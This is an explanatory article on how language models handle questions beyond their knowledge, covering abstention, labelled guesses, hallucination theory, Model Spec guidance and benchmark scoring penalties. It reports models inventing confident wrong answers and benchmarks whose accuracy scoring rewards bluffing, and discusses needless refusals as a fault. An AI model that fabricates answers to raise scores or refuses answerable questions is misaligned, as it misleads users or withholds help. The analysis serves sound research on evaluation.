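# Admitting gaps versus guessing: how language models should answer questions beyond the knowledge they were given, and how to grade the answers

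## What it means to answer beyond the knowledge supplied

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Users sometimes ask questions that a model has no basis for answering, because the documents it was given omit the point, its training text never covered it, or there is no fact to find. Models often answer anyway. When such an answer is plausible but false, researchers call it a *hallucination*, and much of the research on the problem aims to make models admit the gap instead. Measuring whether a model does so is hard because an answer with no basis is sometimes correct.

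For example, a company might give an assistant its staff handbook and invite employees to ask about it. An employee asks how many days of study leave staff get, but the handbook has no entry on study leave. The correct answer is five, which is in a separate record that the assistant has never had access to. The assistant could reply "The handbook does not say," "The handbook does not say, but my guess is five days," or just "Five days."

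Suppose the replies differ in wording but the model has the same information each time: nothing from the handbook, nothing from training about this employer, and at most a loose association between leave and the length of a working week. A *grader* is the person, program or language model that labels a reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. Suppose this grader simply looks for "five", the *reference answer* that it treats as correct. "Five days" passes, and so does the reply in which the model admitted ignorance and then guessed. The reply that gave only a true statement about the handbook fails. If the company had settled on six days, all three would have failed, even though the model would have had the same information.

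Papers on this subject use overlapping terms. *Supplied knowledge* is the material a model is given to answer from, such as documents, search results or a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator writes for an assistant). *Parametric knowledge* is what the model retains from training and can recall without that material. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), a study of conflicts between the two sources, defines parametric knowledge as the information that the model learned during training. It identifies that knowledge by prompting the model with an unfinished statement, such as "Paris is the capital of", and recording the completion. This method works for capitals, but it is too generous for the study leave question because it would count a blind guess of "five" as knowledge.

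An *abstention* is a reply that commits to no answer, whether it declines, states "I don't know" or asks for the missing information. An *admission of ignorance* is a statement in the reply that the model does not know or that its material does not cover the point, and an answer may still follow it. "The handbook does not say" is both. The longer reply is an *admit-then-guess reply*, which admits ignorance but does not abstain, because it then commits to an answer of five. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, instead treats abstention as a matter of degree, from 0 for a plain answer to 1 for a full refusal. Its example of "partial abstention" closely resembles the longer reply: "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." Most of the difficulty in grading comes from deciding which label to give such a reply.

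A *guess* is an answer without a basis that would make it reliably correct, and a *lucky guess* is a guess that matches the correct answer. A *hedge* is wording that signals doubt, such as "I think" or "possibly". Hedging does not reliably indicate a guess, because a model can add "I think" when it names the capital of France and can state a made-up number of leave days without any hedge.

Philosophers mostly agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge, though they disagree about why. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compare five philosophical definitions of knowledge in *Defining Knowledge* and adapt them to language models. Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, and a guess does not count as a belief for him because a belief has to fit with other beliefs. For Robert Nozick, as they present him, a guess is not knowledge because nothing justifies it. In their adaptation, a model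 believes a statement when it assigns the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives, and a justification is some rationale for the statement that people can at least partly trace. The guess of five days is neither a belief nor justified in this sense, provided that the model has no strong preference for five over three or ten. Whether it has such a preference would have to be tested, because the reply alone does not show it.

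### Three kinds of gap

The handbook case is a gap in the supplied material. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most usable definition of such a gap. A context is sufficient when some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it, and insufficient when that information is missing, incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context places him in Paris. This is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Nobody needs to know the true answer to apply the definition, and a context with a wrong answer in it still counts as sufficient. An outdated figure for study leave in the handbook would therefore be an error rather than a gap.

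A model may be able to answer a question from its training even when the supplied material omits the answer. For example, an employee might ask the same assistant how many days of holiday the law guarantees, which the handbook may not mention. Joren and colleagues say that a model should ideally answer correctly wherever the context and its parametric knowledge together suffice, and otherwise abstain or ask for more information. They found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Many correct answers remained even after they removed the questions that a model could answer without context, so recall does not account for everything. Partial clues in the context explain some of the rest, and luck may explain some too, but an accuracy figure cannot separate the two.

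Tasks also differ in which source the model is supposed to use. *Task Matters* (2025), another study of conflicts between context and memory, distinguishes tasks that call for the context alone, parametric knowledge alone, or both. An employer who wants answers strictly from the handbook, for example, has ruled out answers from the model's memory, even correct ones.

A second kind of gap is in the model's own knowledge, when somebody knows the fact but the model does not. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model of the time, for the first author's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as he was born in autumn. The same four researchers, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, give another case in a later journal article,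 *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025 they asked three assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up; one organisation that does use the initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain. A careful person would probably have asked where the user had come across the letters, but none of the assistants did.

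The last kind of gap arises when a question has no available answer. Nobody can tell an employee how much study leave the company will grant in 2045. Nor can anyone explain why the company cut study leave from ten days to five if it never did, because that question rests on a false premise. OpenAI argues in its summary of the 2025 paper that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no available answer, whatever the model's size or the quality of its search. The boundary with ordinary ignorance is a little blurred, since a birthday that appears in no public record is a definite fact but is, for practical purposes, unavailable.

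The distinction matters because each gap needs a different fix. A new paragraph can fill a gap in the handbook, and a web search or further training may supply what the model doesn't know, but none of these helps with a question that has no answer. A guess of "five days" can also turn out to be right, whereas any reason given for a cut that never happened is wrong. The best reply to a false premise corrects it instead of only saying "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of test questions for abstention, instructs its grading model to count pointing out a flaw in the question as abstaining.

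None of these is the same as refusing a harmful request. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may know the chemistry well. Wen and colleagues put both kinds of refusal into one framework, which scores the query's answerability, the model's confidence and human values, and calls for full abstention if any score is zero. This suits an engineer who needs a single decision about whether the system should answer. It is less useful for studying how a model handles its own ignorance, because a safety refusal gives no information about that. Anyone who counts abstentions has to take the safety refusals out first, and can't identify them by wording alone, since "I can't help with that" fits both kinds.

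### Why a model produces an answer at all

The habit of guessing starts in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. This rewards text that resembles the collection. Sentences about leave entitlements usually contain a number of days, so "five days" is a likely phrase whatever a particular employer grants. Likely spelling and grammar are nearly always correct, because the same patterns recur millions of times. But a person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen and retained it can't work it out. Pretraining pushes the model just as strongly to produce a date whether or not it has retained the right one.

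Kalai and colleagues turned this into a theorem about arbitrary facts. Its short form is that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, one should expect errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The result extends Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, whose version had no prompts and no "I don't know". The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

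error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training text each assign to the responses the model rates as likely.

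The correction terms are not always small. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the floor is about 8% for one million training examples and about 18% for a hundred million. The "at least 20%" figure holds only in the limit of very large training sets.

The theorem uses the share of facts seen only once in training to estimate how much a model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. It does not claim that models forget whatever they have seen only once. Suppose that a collection holds ten birthday statements, eight about Einstein and one each about two people with obituaries in a local paper. Two of the ten statements are about people mentioned only once, so Turing's method estimates about a 20% chance that the next birthday statement will concern someone new. (Ten statements are far too few for the theorem, but the intuition is the same.) For that new person, the proof in the supplement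 to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the correct date as if it were picked only after training ended, so nothing in the model can point towards it. A calibrated model still gives dates about as often as its training text does, and nearly all the dates it gives for new people are wrong.

The supplement also constructs a model that comes close to the floor. It memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions it abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks uniformly among the possible answers, so a birthday guess is right one time in 365. A guess about study leave is far more likely to be right. If ten figures are plausible, a blind guess is right one time in ten, and an informed guess can do better because five is surely a more common allowance than seven.

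The theorem assumes that answers are uniformly random and independent of one another, but leave policies are neither. It also assumes error-free training data, a single way of writing each fact, and questions drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these three assumptions fail. But where real facts follow partial patterns, a model can guess well enough to do better than the theorem allows.

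The δ matters more. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and the theorem allows this because such a model is badly calibrated in the relevant sense, so δ is large and the bound has no force. That is why the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues describes hallucination as inevitable only for base models, the raw product of pretraining. Later training could in principle teach the model to abstain, although tests that score only accuracy reward guessing. However, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove within Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework that a model which generates statements outside its training data will, with high probability, generate false ones, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone does not fix this. That framework is crude, as they acknowledge. It counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could have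 produced it, so a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks would be a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia.

The experimental support is decent but comes from small systems. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models that predict each item from the one before it, using 10,000 film records. As the once-seen share went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. The hallucination rate also rose with the once-seen share when they fine-tuned (trained further) two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, two older language models, on invented biographies. As far as these papers show, nobody has run the equivalent test on a frontier model with its real training data.

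The bound is also only a minimum. Books and articles are mentioned many times, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason why models must invent their titles, yet invented references became one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store titles less well than a database would. If so, a model can also guess about things that appear many times in its training text.

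## Deciding what the model should say when it has no basis for an answer

A model with no basis for an answer can do more than say "five days" or "I don't know". It can offer a figure labeled as a guess, give a range, ask the employee for another document, or decline and name someone who would know. Choosing well takes a few checks, and their order matters because an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

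### The checks, in order

The model should start with the supplied material. For the study leave question, it should look for the entry itself and for the same benefit under other names, such as "training days" or "professional development". "The handbook does not say" is a factual claim, and it is false if the figure appears under another heading. A passage on the right topic may still not answer the question. If the handbook's only rule is that staff must agree study leave with their manager, no number follows from it. When a number does follow from a passage, the model can give it plainly and name the passage.

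If the handbook doesn't answer the question, the model has to work out whether the task allows any other source. If the employer told it to answer from the handbook alone, its memory is irrelevant and it only has to decide how to decline. Otherwise it should look further before it guesses. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to fill gaps from context or from trusted sources such as files and web searches, and to ask the user only if they were still uncertain.

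The model then estimates its chance of being right. One test that takes little compute, which Kalai and colleagues used in their 2026 experiments, is to have the model answer twice independently and compare the answers. A model that answers "five" and then "twelve" has little basis for either answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer, because it might say "five" every time only because a working week has five days. This example assumes that the guess of five days has a one in five chance of being right.

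The harm an error does depends on the situation and sometimes on the error's direction. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, where an overestimate is especially dangerous. An employee who is just curious is barely affected by hearing "six" when the correct answer is five, but one who books a ten-day course because the assistant said "ten" could lose a week's pay. The model usually can't distinguish between these two employees.

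Finally, the model should weigh the answer's chance of being right against the harm an error would do. An answer is worth giving when that chance exceeds the correctness threshold, which rises as errors become more harmful. "Five days" has a one in five chance of being right, so it is worth giving only if the threshold is below one in five. Labeling the figure as a guess can reduce the harm of an error, since the reader should then rely on it less.

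| Reply | When it fits | Wording for the study leave question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | The handbook gives the figure (here it does not) | "You get five days a year, according to the handbook's section on leave." |
| Labelled guess | The task allows other sources, one figure is more likely than the rest, and an error is cheap | "The handbook does not mention study leave. My guess is five days, but only because that is one working week. HR can confirm the figure." |
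| Less specific answer | A range is much more likely to be right than any single figure and is still of some use | "The handbook does not mention study leave. If the company offers it, I would expect between two and ten days a year, but HR would have to confirm that." |
| Clarifying question | The user may have the missing information | "The handbook does not mention study leave. Do you have your contract or another leave policy that I could check?" |
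| Abstention | The instructions rule out other sources, or a guess would do more harm than good | "The handbook does not say how much study leave staff get. HR should be able to tell you." |

A less specific answer is less detailed but more likely to be right. If every whole number from one to ten is equally plausible, a single figure is right one time in ten, and the range from two to ten is right nine times in ten. A range can also be too wide to be useful, such as "between 0 and 365 days", which is certain to be right. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 text about how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable answers, but "127" is a violation because the precision is unjustified.

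A clarifying question helps only if its answer could change the reply. Asking "Are you full-time or part-time?" doesn't help, because the handbook has no study leave figure for either group. Asking for the contract is better, because it may specify study leave. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in two examples. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and note that it has assumed that city. If a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", the model should ask which team they mean, because three well-known teams have that name, unless earlier conversations show which team the user follows. A clarifying question counts as an abstention, but it keeps the conversation going for the user.

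### How the setting changes the best reply

An employer may restrict the assistant to the handbook so that every answer comes from text the company has approved. If the handbook omits the legal minimum for holiday, the assistant should then withhold that figure, even if it could give it correctly. The assistant would still break the restriction if it gave the figure and labelled it as coming from outside the handbook.

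But the assistant would mislead the user if it replied "I don't know" about the legal minimum when it does know. OpenAI's 2025 text forbids models to apply a developer's instruction quietly in a way that misleads the user, unless the developer has marked the instruction as confidential. In its example, a developer has allowed only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. In the approved reply, the model says it can't answer in miles and gives the distance in kilometres. The equivalent here would be "I can only answer from the handbook, and it does not cover the legal minimum." For study leave, the assistant has no knowledge to withhold, so "the handbook does not say" is a complete answer.

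An assistant without that restriction can also offer a guess. An employee deciding whether to apply for a three-day course may find it useful to hear that five days of study leave is a reasonable guess, provided that they check with HR before booking. If asked about the legal minimum, the same assistant could say that the handbook doesn't mention it and then give a figure from memory. Both replies go beyond the handbook, but the model has a sound basis only for the second. It should therefore label each answer "my guess" or "from memory" so that the employee knows what the answer is based on.

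An exam calls for different behaviour. For tests without an error penalty, Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to make its best guess if unsure. "Five" is then the right reply, and an honest one, since whoever set the question asked for guesses and will read it as one. Abstaining would mean ignoring the instruction. People already adapt like this, guessing more in exams than in everyday life. Kalai and colleagues complain that most current tests reward guessing but don't state how answers are scored, which leaves models "always in exam mode". An employee who asks about study leave has not set an exam, and may assume that the assistant looked up the answer if it just says "five".

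### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In its section on expressing uncertainty, OpenAI's October 2025 text offers a rule of thumb that the model should mention doubt whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. This matters more when the doubt is greater or a wrong answer could do more harm. The text suggests "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when the model has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" when it has one that could well be wrong. It says the model should not give percentages unless a user or developer asks for them.

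The same section ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking doesn't settle whether the model should offer a labelled guess. Such a guess ranks just above no answer if it is right and just below if it is wrong, and the model has to choose before the guess is known to be right or wrong.

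So what matters is how far apart the places are. Suppose that a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −2. A labelled guess of five days, with its one in five chance, then averages

0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.24

and the model should abstain. If a hedged wrong answer costs only 0.1, the average becomes

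0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.08

and the model should guess. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking. They agree about the unlabelled "five days", which averages −1.4 either way.

OpenAI's examples also conflict, treating a hedged wrong answer as a minor fault in one case and a serious one in another. The first is a hard competition math problem. A response that admits failing to solve it has "minor issues", and so does one that gives a wrong number but identifies a doubtful assumption behind it. The second example asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a 32-character code computed from the text by a fixed procedure. The approved reply is "I'm not sure", with a recommendation to use the proper tool, and a wrong hash introduced by "I believe it's" is a violation.

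OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but there is a sensible reason for it. A flawed solution with its weak step marked gives the user something to check, whereas a guessed hash has essentially no chance of being right and shows no working. The study leave guess falls in between, because it might well be right but contains nothing to check except the number.

The harm an error could do also matters. In an example with a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, "It looks like ibuprofen" is a violation despite the hedge, and the approved reply asks for the name of the medicine. But when a user asks why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI approves of a reply that gives reported and possible reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them. A reply that dismisses the whole matter as speculation is a violation. OpenAI seems to want guesses where there is partial evidence and an error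 would do little harm. It does not give a rule for questions where there is almost no evidence and an error would do modest harm, such as one about study leave.

Hedging a good answer is also a fault in these examples. A model can recall the MD5 hash of "hello" because it appears in many programming tutorials. Giving the right hash but prefacing it with "If I remember correctly" is a minor issue. It is fully acceptable to give the hash and explain that it is widespread on the web and that a dedicated tool is the best way to compute hashes. Both answers convey the same limitation, but the second also includes where the hash came from.

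Admissions of ignorance are harder to interpret because a model may be instructed to claim ignorance of something it knows. OpenAI tells the model to answer as if it did not know when a straight answer would reveal confidential or dangerous information. For instance, if a user probes for a way to make a chemical weapon, the approved reply begins "I'm not aware of any such applications". OpenAI openly calls this a lie of omission and expects such prompts to be extremely rare in normal use.

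All of this was the position in October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document several times since. Kalai and colleagues summarise the December 2025 version as ranking correct answers first, no answer second and wrong answers last, and they call the ranking "vague". Their summary omits hedged answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

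A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new text as organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and reports that OpenAI has retired much of its detailed style guidance. The phrases suggested in 2025 may therefore no longer apply. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them "philosophically and practically similar".

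The October 2026 text has an example that resembles a labelled guess. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. The person can correct this guess because it is about what they want, but the employee who asks about study leave doesn't know the answer and so can't correct "five days". CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

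Anthropic guides its model, Claude, with a document it calls a constitution. According to thezvi, OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic's approach probably leaves more to the model's judgement, including whether to add "my guess is five" after admitting that the handbook has no answer.

### For and against the labelled guess

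The argument for labelled guesses is that they give the user all the information the model has. "The handbook does not mention study leave, but my guess is five days" includes everything in a bare abstention and adds a little more. It is honest because it makes clear that the handbook is silent and that the figure is a guess. It is also easy to check, since HR can simply confirm or correct the figure. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the model should generally attempt the request and mention what information would improve the result, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult.

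However, a guess can lose its label when someone passes it on. The employee tells a manager that "the assistant said five", the manager enters 5 in a spreadsheet, and the next person to open it can't tell that the number was a guess. Software that extracts a number from the reply drops the label immediately. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) mention the American lawyer who was professionally sanctioned for submitting cases fabricated by ChatGPT to a court. That episode shows that a made-up answer can reach a court, but it doesn't test whether a clear label would have stopped it.

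Tao and colleagues cite two user studies, Kim and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025), as evidence that people adjust how much they rely on a model to how confident it appears. They also say that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy on the task. This evidence counts against the worry that readers ignore labels entirely. But it covers only the person who reads the reply, not a colleague who later receives the number without the label.

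A user who trusts "I'm sure" and discounts "I think" benefits only if the model is right more often when it writes "I'm sure". Tao and colleagues tested this by converting the hedges in models' answers into confidence scores and comparing the scores with whether the answers were correct. One of their measures is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

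On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5-mini scored 0.76, and 0.81 when the prompt told it to hedge if uncertain. On two other question sets it scored 0.54 and 0.57, rising to 0.60 and 0.67 with the instruction. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.47 on SimpleQA, slightly worse than chance. The measure counts outright abstentions as zero confidence, so some of GPT-5-mini's success may come from answering "I don't know" rather than from hedging. At best, ordinary hedges such as "I think" were an inconsistent guide to whether these models' answers were correct.

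Readers may not agree on what a hedge means. To build their scoring tool, Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of 10,000 sentences expressing different degrees of confidence. They kept only the 12,762 ratings that fell close to the average their more careful raters gave for the same degree of confidence. Some of the spread came from carelessness rather than disagreement, though readers of a chat assistant can be careless too. A few raters, for example, gave 100 out of 100 to an apology for being unable to answer, which their instructions told them to score as 0.

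These results concern words such as "probably" and "I think", but they don't test statements like "the handbook does not mention study leave", which gives the employee a definite fact about the source that anyone with the handbook can verify. A labelled guess should therefore rely mainly on that kind of statement and keep the label next to the figure, as in "a guess of five days". Even so, a guess is of very little use if the model has no reason to prefer five to three or ten, and abstaining is better when people will copy the figure into a form. Guessing is easier to justify when the model has partial evidence, the user can check it quickly, and nobody else is likely to depend on the number.

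### The cost of abstaining too often

A model that declined every question would give no wrong answers, but it would be useless. Milder versions of this fault are common enough that OpenAI's 2025 text warns against several. In its mathematics example, replying "This question is too hard for me" is a violation, while honestly reporting a failed attempt is only a minor issue. In its example of a blurry pill bottle, "I can't answer that" is a violation, and so is a wild guess. The user learns nothing from either refusal about what the model tried or what to do next.

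Kalai and colleagues provide figures on the trade-off. They gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first without special instructions and then with a rule that made the model abstain whenever two of its answers disagreed. They report accuracy, along with a score that subtracts a point for every wrong answer. The difference between the two gives the share of wrong answers, to within rounding:

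| Model | Right answers, before and after the rule | Wrong answers, before and after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The rule removed far more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but the ratio varied. GPT-5 avoided about four errors for each right answer it lost, and Gemini 3 Pro about two. For a Gemini user, the rule is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers about medicines surely do that much harm, but quite possibly not wrong answers in a pub quiz.

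Some of those lost right answers were probably lucky guesses, since a model that gives two different answers to the same question often has no firm basis for either. Losing them may suit a researcher who wants to measure knowledge, but a user who needed a correct date is worse off without it, even if the model would only have guessed it. These are also benchmark results, which don't measure what people do after a model abstains. An employee who is told "the handbook does not say" may ask HR and have the right figure within an hour, or may ask another chatbot that invents one.

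When a model abstains, it can still help the user by saying where the answer is likely to be, as in the last reply in the table of wordings. It can also abstain only on the part it can't answer. If an employee asks about annual leave and study leave in one message, and the handbook covers only annual leave, the assistant should give the annual leave figure and abstain on study leave.

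## Setting the score for right, wrong and withheld answers

A test of whether a model admits its gaps has to assign points to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, so a wrong guess of "six days" and an abstention such as "the handbook does not say" both earn zero.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

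If the guess of five days has a one in five chance of being right, it scores 0.2 points on average, and abstaining scores 0. Guessing would still have the higher average score if the chance were one in a thousand.

In Observation 1 of their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues state that if a grader gives every reply either 0 or 1, and every abstention 0, abstaining never has the best expected score, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The proof assumes that the list of plausible replies is finite and that at least one of them is correct. The replies' chances of being correct must then add up to at least 1, so at least one reply has a chance above zero and a higher expected score than abstaining. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, as Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025, because a search sometimes finds nothing useful and the model must then choose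 between a guess and a certain zero.

The mathematics is close to trivial, but the effect on published scores is large. In 2026 the same researchers ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the bare questions and then with an added instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess if unsure:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Right minus wrong |
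|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

On the bare questions, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, even though it answered more than three in four wrong. Taking one point off for each error puts it far behind, at about −56 against −5 for the other model.

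GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini on the bare questions because it withheld guesses. In the rows with the instruction to guess, it was slightly more accurate than o4-mini. The instruction cut its unanswered share by 61.7 points but raised its share of right answers by only 5.8 points. Its accuracy score therefore improved even though fewer than one in ten of the added answers was right.

Developers use such scores to choose between training data, methods and versions of a model, so behavior that raises the score tends to persist. Kalai and colleagues checked how common the incentive is by reviewing ten influential benchmarks, taken from four leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams), SWE-bench (which checks whether a software repair passes its tests) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level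 questions).

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, and such graders sometimes accept a long wrong answer, which slightly increases the incentive to bluff.

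The review samples only ten benchmarks, all from those that leaderboards feature. HELM, one of the collections it drew on, also contains BBQ, a test of social bias in which "unknown" is often the listed correct answer. Observation 1 is not a problem on those questions, because the model earns the point by admitting ignorance. But BBQ is on HELM's safety leaderboard, not its flagship one.

### Taking points off for wrong answers

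The usual remedy is to subtract an error penalty, L, for each wrong answer, while a right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − L(1 − p)

from answering. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L) = t

where t is the correctness threshold. Turned round, L = t/(1 − t), so an examiner can start from either number. The last column below applies each penalty to the handbook guess, with p = 0.2:

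| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for guessing "five days" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | +0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −7.0 |

With a penalty of 3, for instance, the guess averages 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.2, and the model should abstain. It breaks even at a penalty of 0.25. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula makes it 3.)

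An examiner can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L, so the same reply always has the highest expected score under both schemes. Kalai and colleagues prefer giving credit for abstaining because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of a mark, answering has a higher expected score only when one is more than 75% sure.

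The formula doesn't set the penalty. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, mentions a penalty of 9, at which a model's total is positive only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right. None of the models tested came near 90%. According to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of lecture notes, Anthropic used a penalty of 1 in a 2026 evaluation and called the result a net score. Kalai and colleagues object that no single penalty suits every question. A wrong birthday is usually harmless, but it could be very harmful in a hospital that needs the date to verify a patient's treatment.

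### Exam corrections and Chow's reject rule

Examiners dealt with this problem in people long before language models existed. On a multiple-choice question with k options, a blind guess is right one time in k. Taking off 1/(k − 1) for an error makes such a guess worth

1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 0

on average. The American SAT used to take off a quarter of a point, which is the right amount for five options. The blog post *A better way to fill in those missing bubbles* (2026) describes the old SAT questions as having four, but with four options a blind guess would still gain a sixteenth of a point on average, and the deduction that cancels it is a third.

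But the post's main argument, that the deduction did not penalize guessing, is sound. On average, a blind guess lost nothing, and a student who could rule out one of the five options gained by guessing among the rest. Test-takers read the rule as a penalty anyway, and the SAT dropped it.

The exam correction sets the threshold at 1/k, the success rate of pure chance. The handbook guess, which has a one-in-five chance of being right, would break even under the old SAT rule. Penalties of 1, 3 or 9 are meant to discourage informed guesses too, because a wrong answer from an assistant can do harm, whereas a wrong answer in an exam only adds noise to the mark.

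That reasoning is closer to a result that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines, which can assign an item to a category or reject it, for example by passing it to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule in terms of a rejection cost, c. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and c for a rejection. If the machine's best category has probability p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The machine should answer only when this is less than c, which means when p is above 1 − c. Chow's 1 − c is the correctness threshold t. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the machine should answer only when p is above 80%.

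Chow also described the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies his analysis to measurement in quantum physics, notes that rejecting more items reduces errors with diminishing returns. The least certain items are rejected first, and many of those would have been errors. Later rejections increasingly remove answers that would have been right.

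The rule is optimal only if the machine's probability estimates are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. The 2020 paper weakens this objection by pointing out that an estimate only needs to fall on the correct side of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A badly overconfident language model will still end up on the wrong side and get a lower penalised score, as intended in a test of whether models can recognise gaps in their knowledge.

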